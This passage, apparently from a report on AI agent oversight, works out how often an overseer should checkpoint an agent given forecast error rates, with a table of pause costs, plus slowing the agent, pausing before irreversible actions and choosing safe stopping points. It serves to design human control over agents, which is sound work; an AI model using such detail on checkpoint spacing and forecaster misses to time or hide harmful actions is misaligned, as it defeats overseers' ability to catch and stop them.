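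For an agent that takes separate actions, let e be the chance that the forecast is wrong about any one action, and q the chance of an error that the overseer will accept between checkpoints. The number of actions between checkpoints should be no more than

n = q/e

The chance of at least one error in n actions is never more than n × e, so this rule works even when errors cluster. If accuracy falls with distance, e must be the error rate for the most distant action forecast. The table uses a q of 10% and the same 600-action job, which takes 40 minutes without reviews. Each checkpoint pauses the agent for 2 minutes.

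| Forecast error per action | Actions between checkpoints | Time added by pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 10 | 2 hours |
| 0.33% | 30 | 40 minutes |
| 0.1% | 100 | 12 minutes |

A forecaster that has to predict the exact command would fail this test at the first action, since the one-step match rate in *AOSpec* was 20.9%. An overseer who worries only about harmful actions can count only the harmful actions the forecaster misses as errors. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and the forecaster catches 90% of those, e is 0.0001. Even with a stricter q of 1%, the agent could take 100 actions between checkpoints.

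An overseer can slow the agent down instead of stopping it. If the agent takes one action every 12 seconds instead of every 4, an overseer who responds within 2 minutes is at most 10 actions behind instead of 30. The job then takes 2 hours. Pausing after every 10 actions would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, but the agent would take no actions during each review.

Checkpoints can also depend on the agent's next action. If 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated across its customers' agents, a 600-action job contains about five irreversible actions. Pausing before each would add only 10 minutes to the job, if the software can recognise them.

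The agent also has to stop somewhere safe. An agent that pauses halfway through moving a database may leave customers' records split between two systems, so the checkpoint should come before the move or after it.
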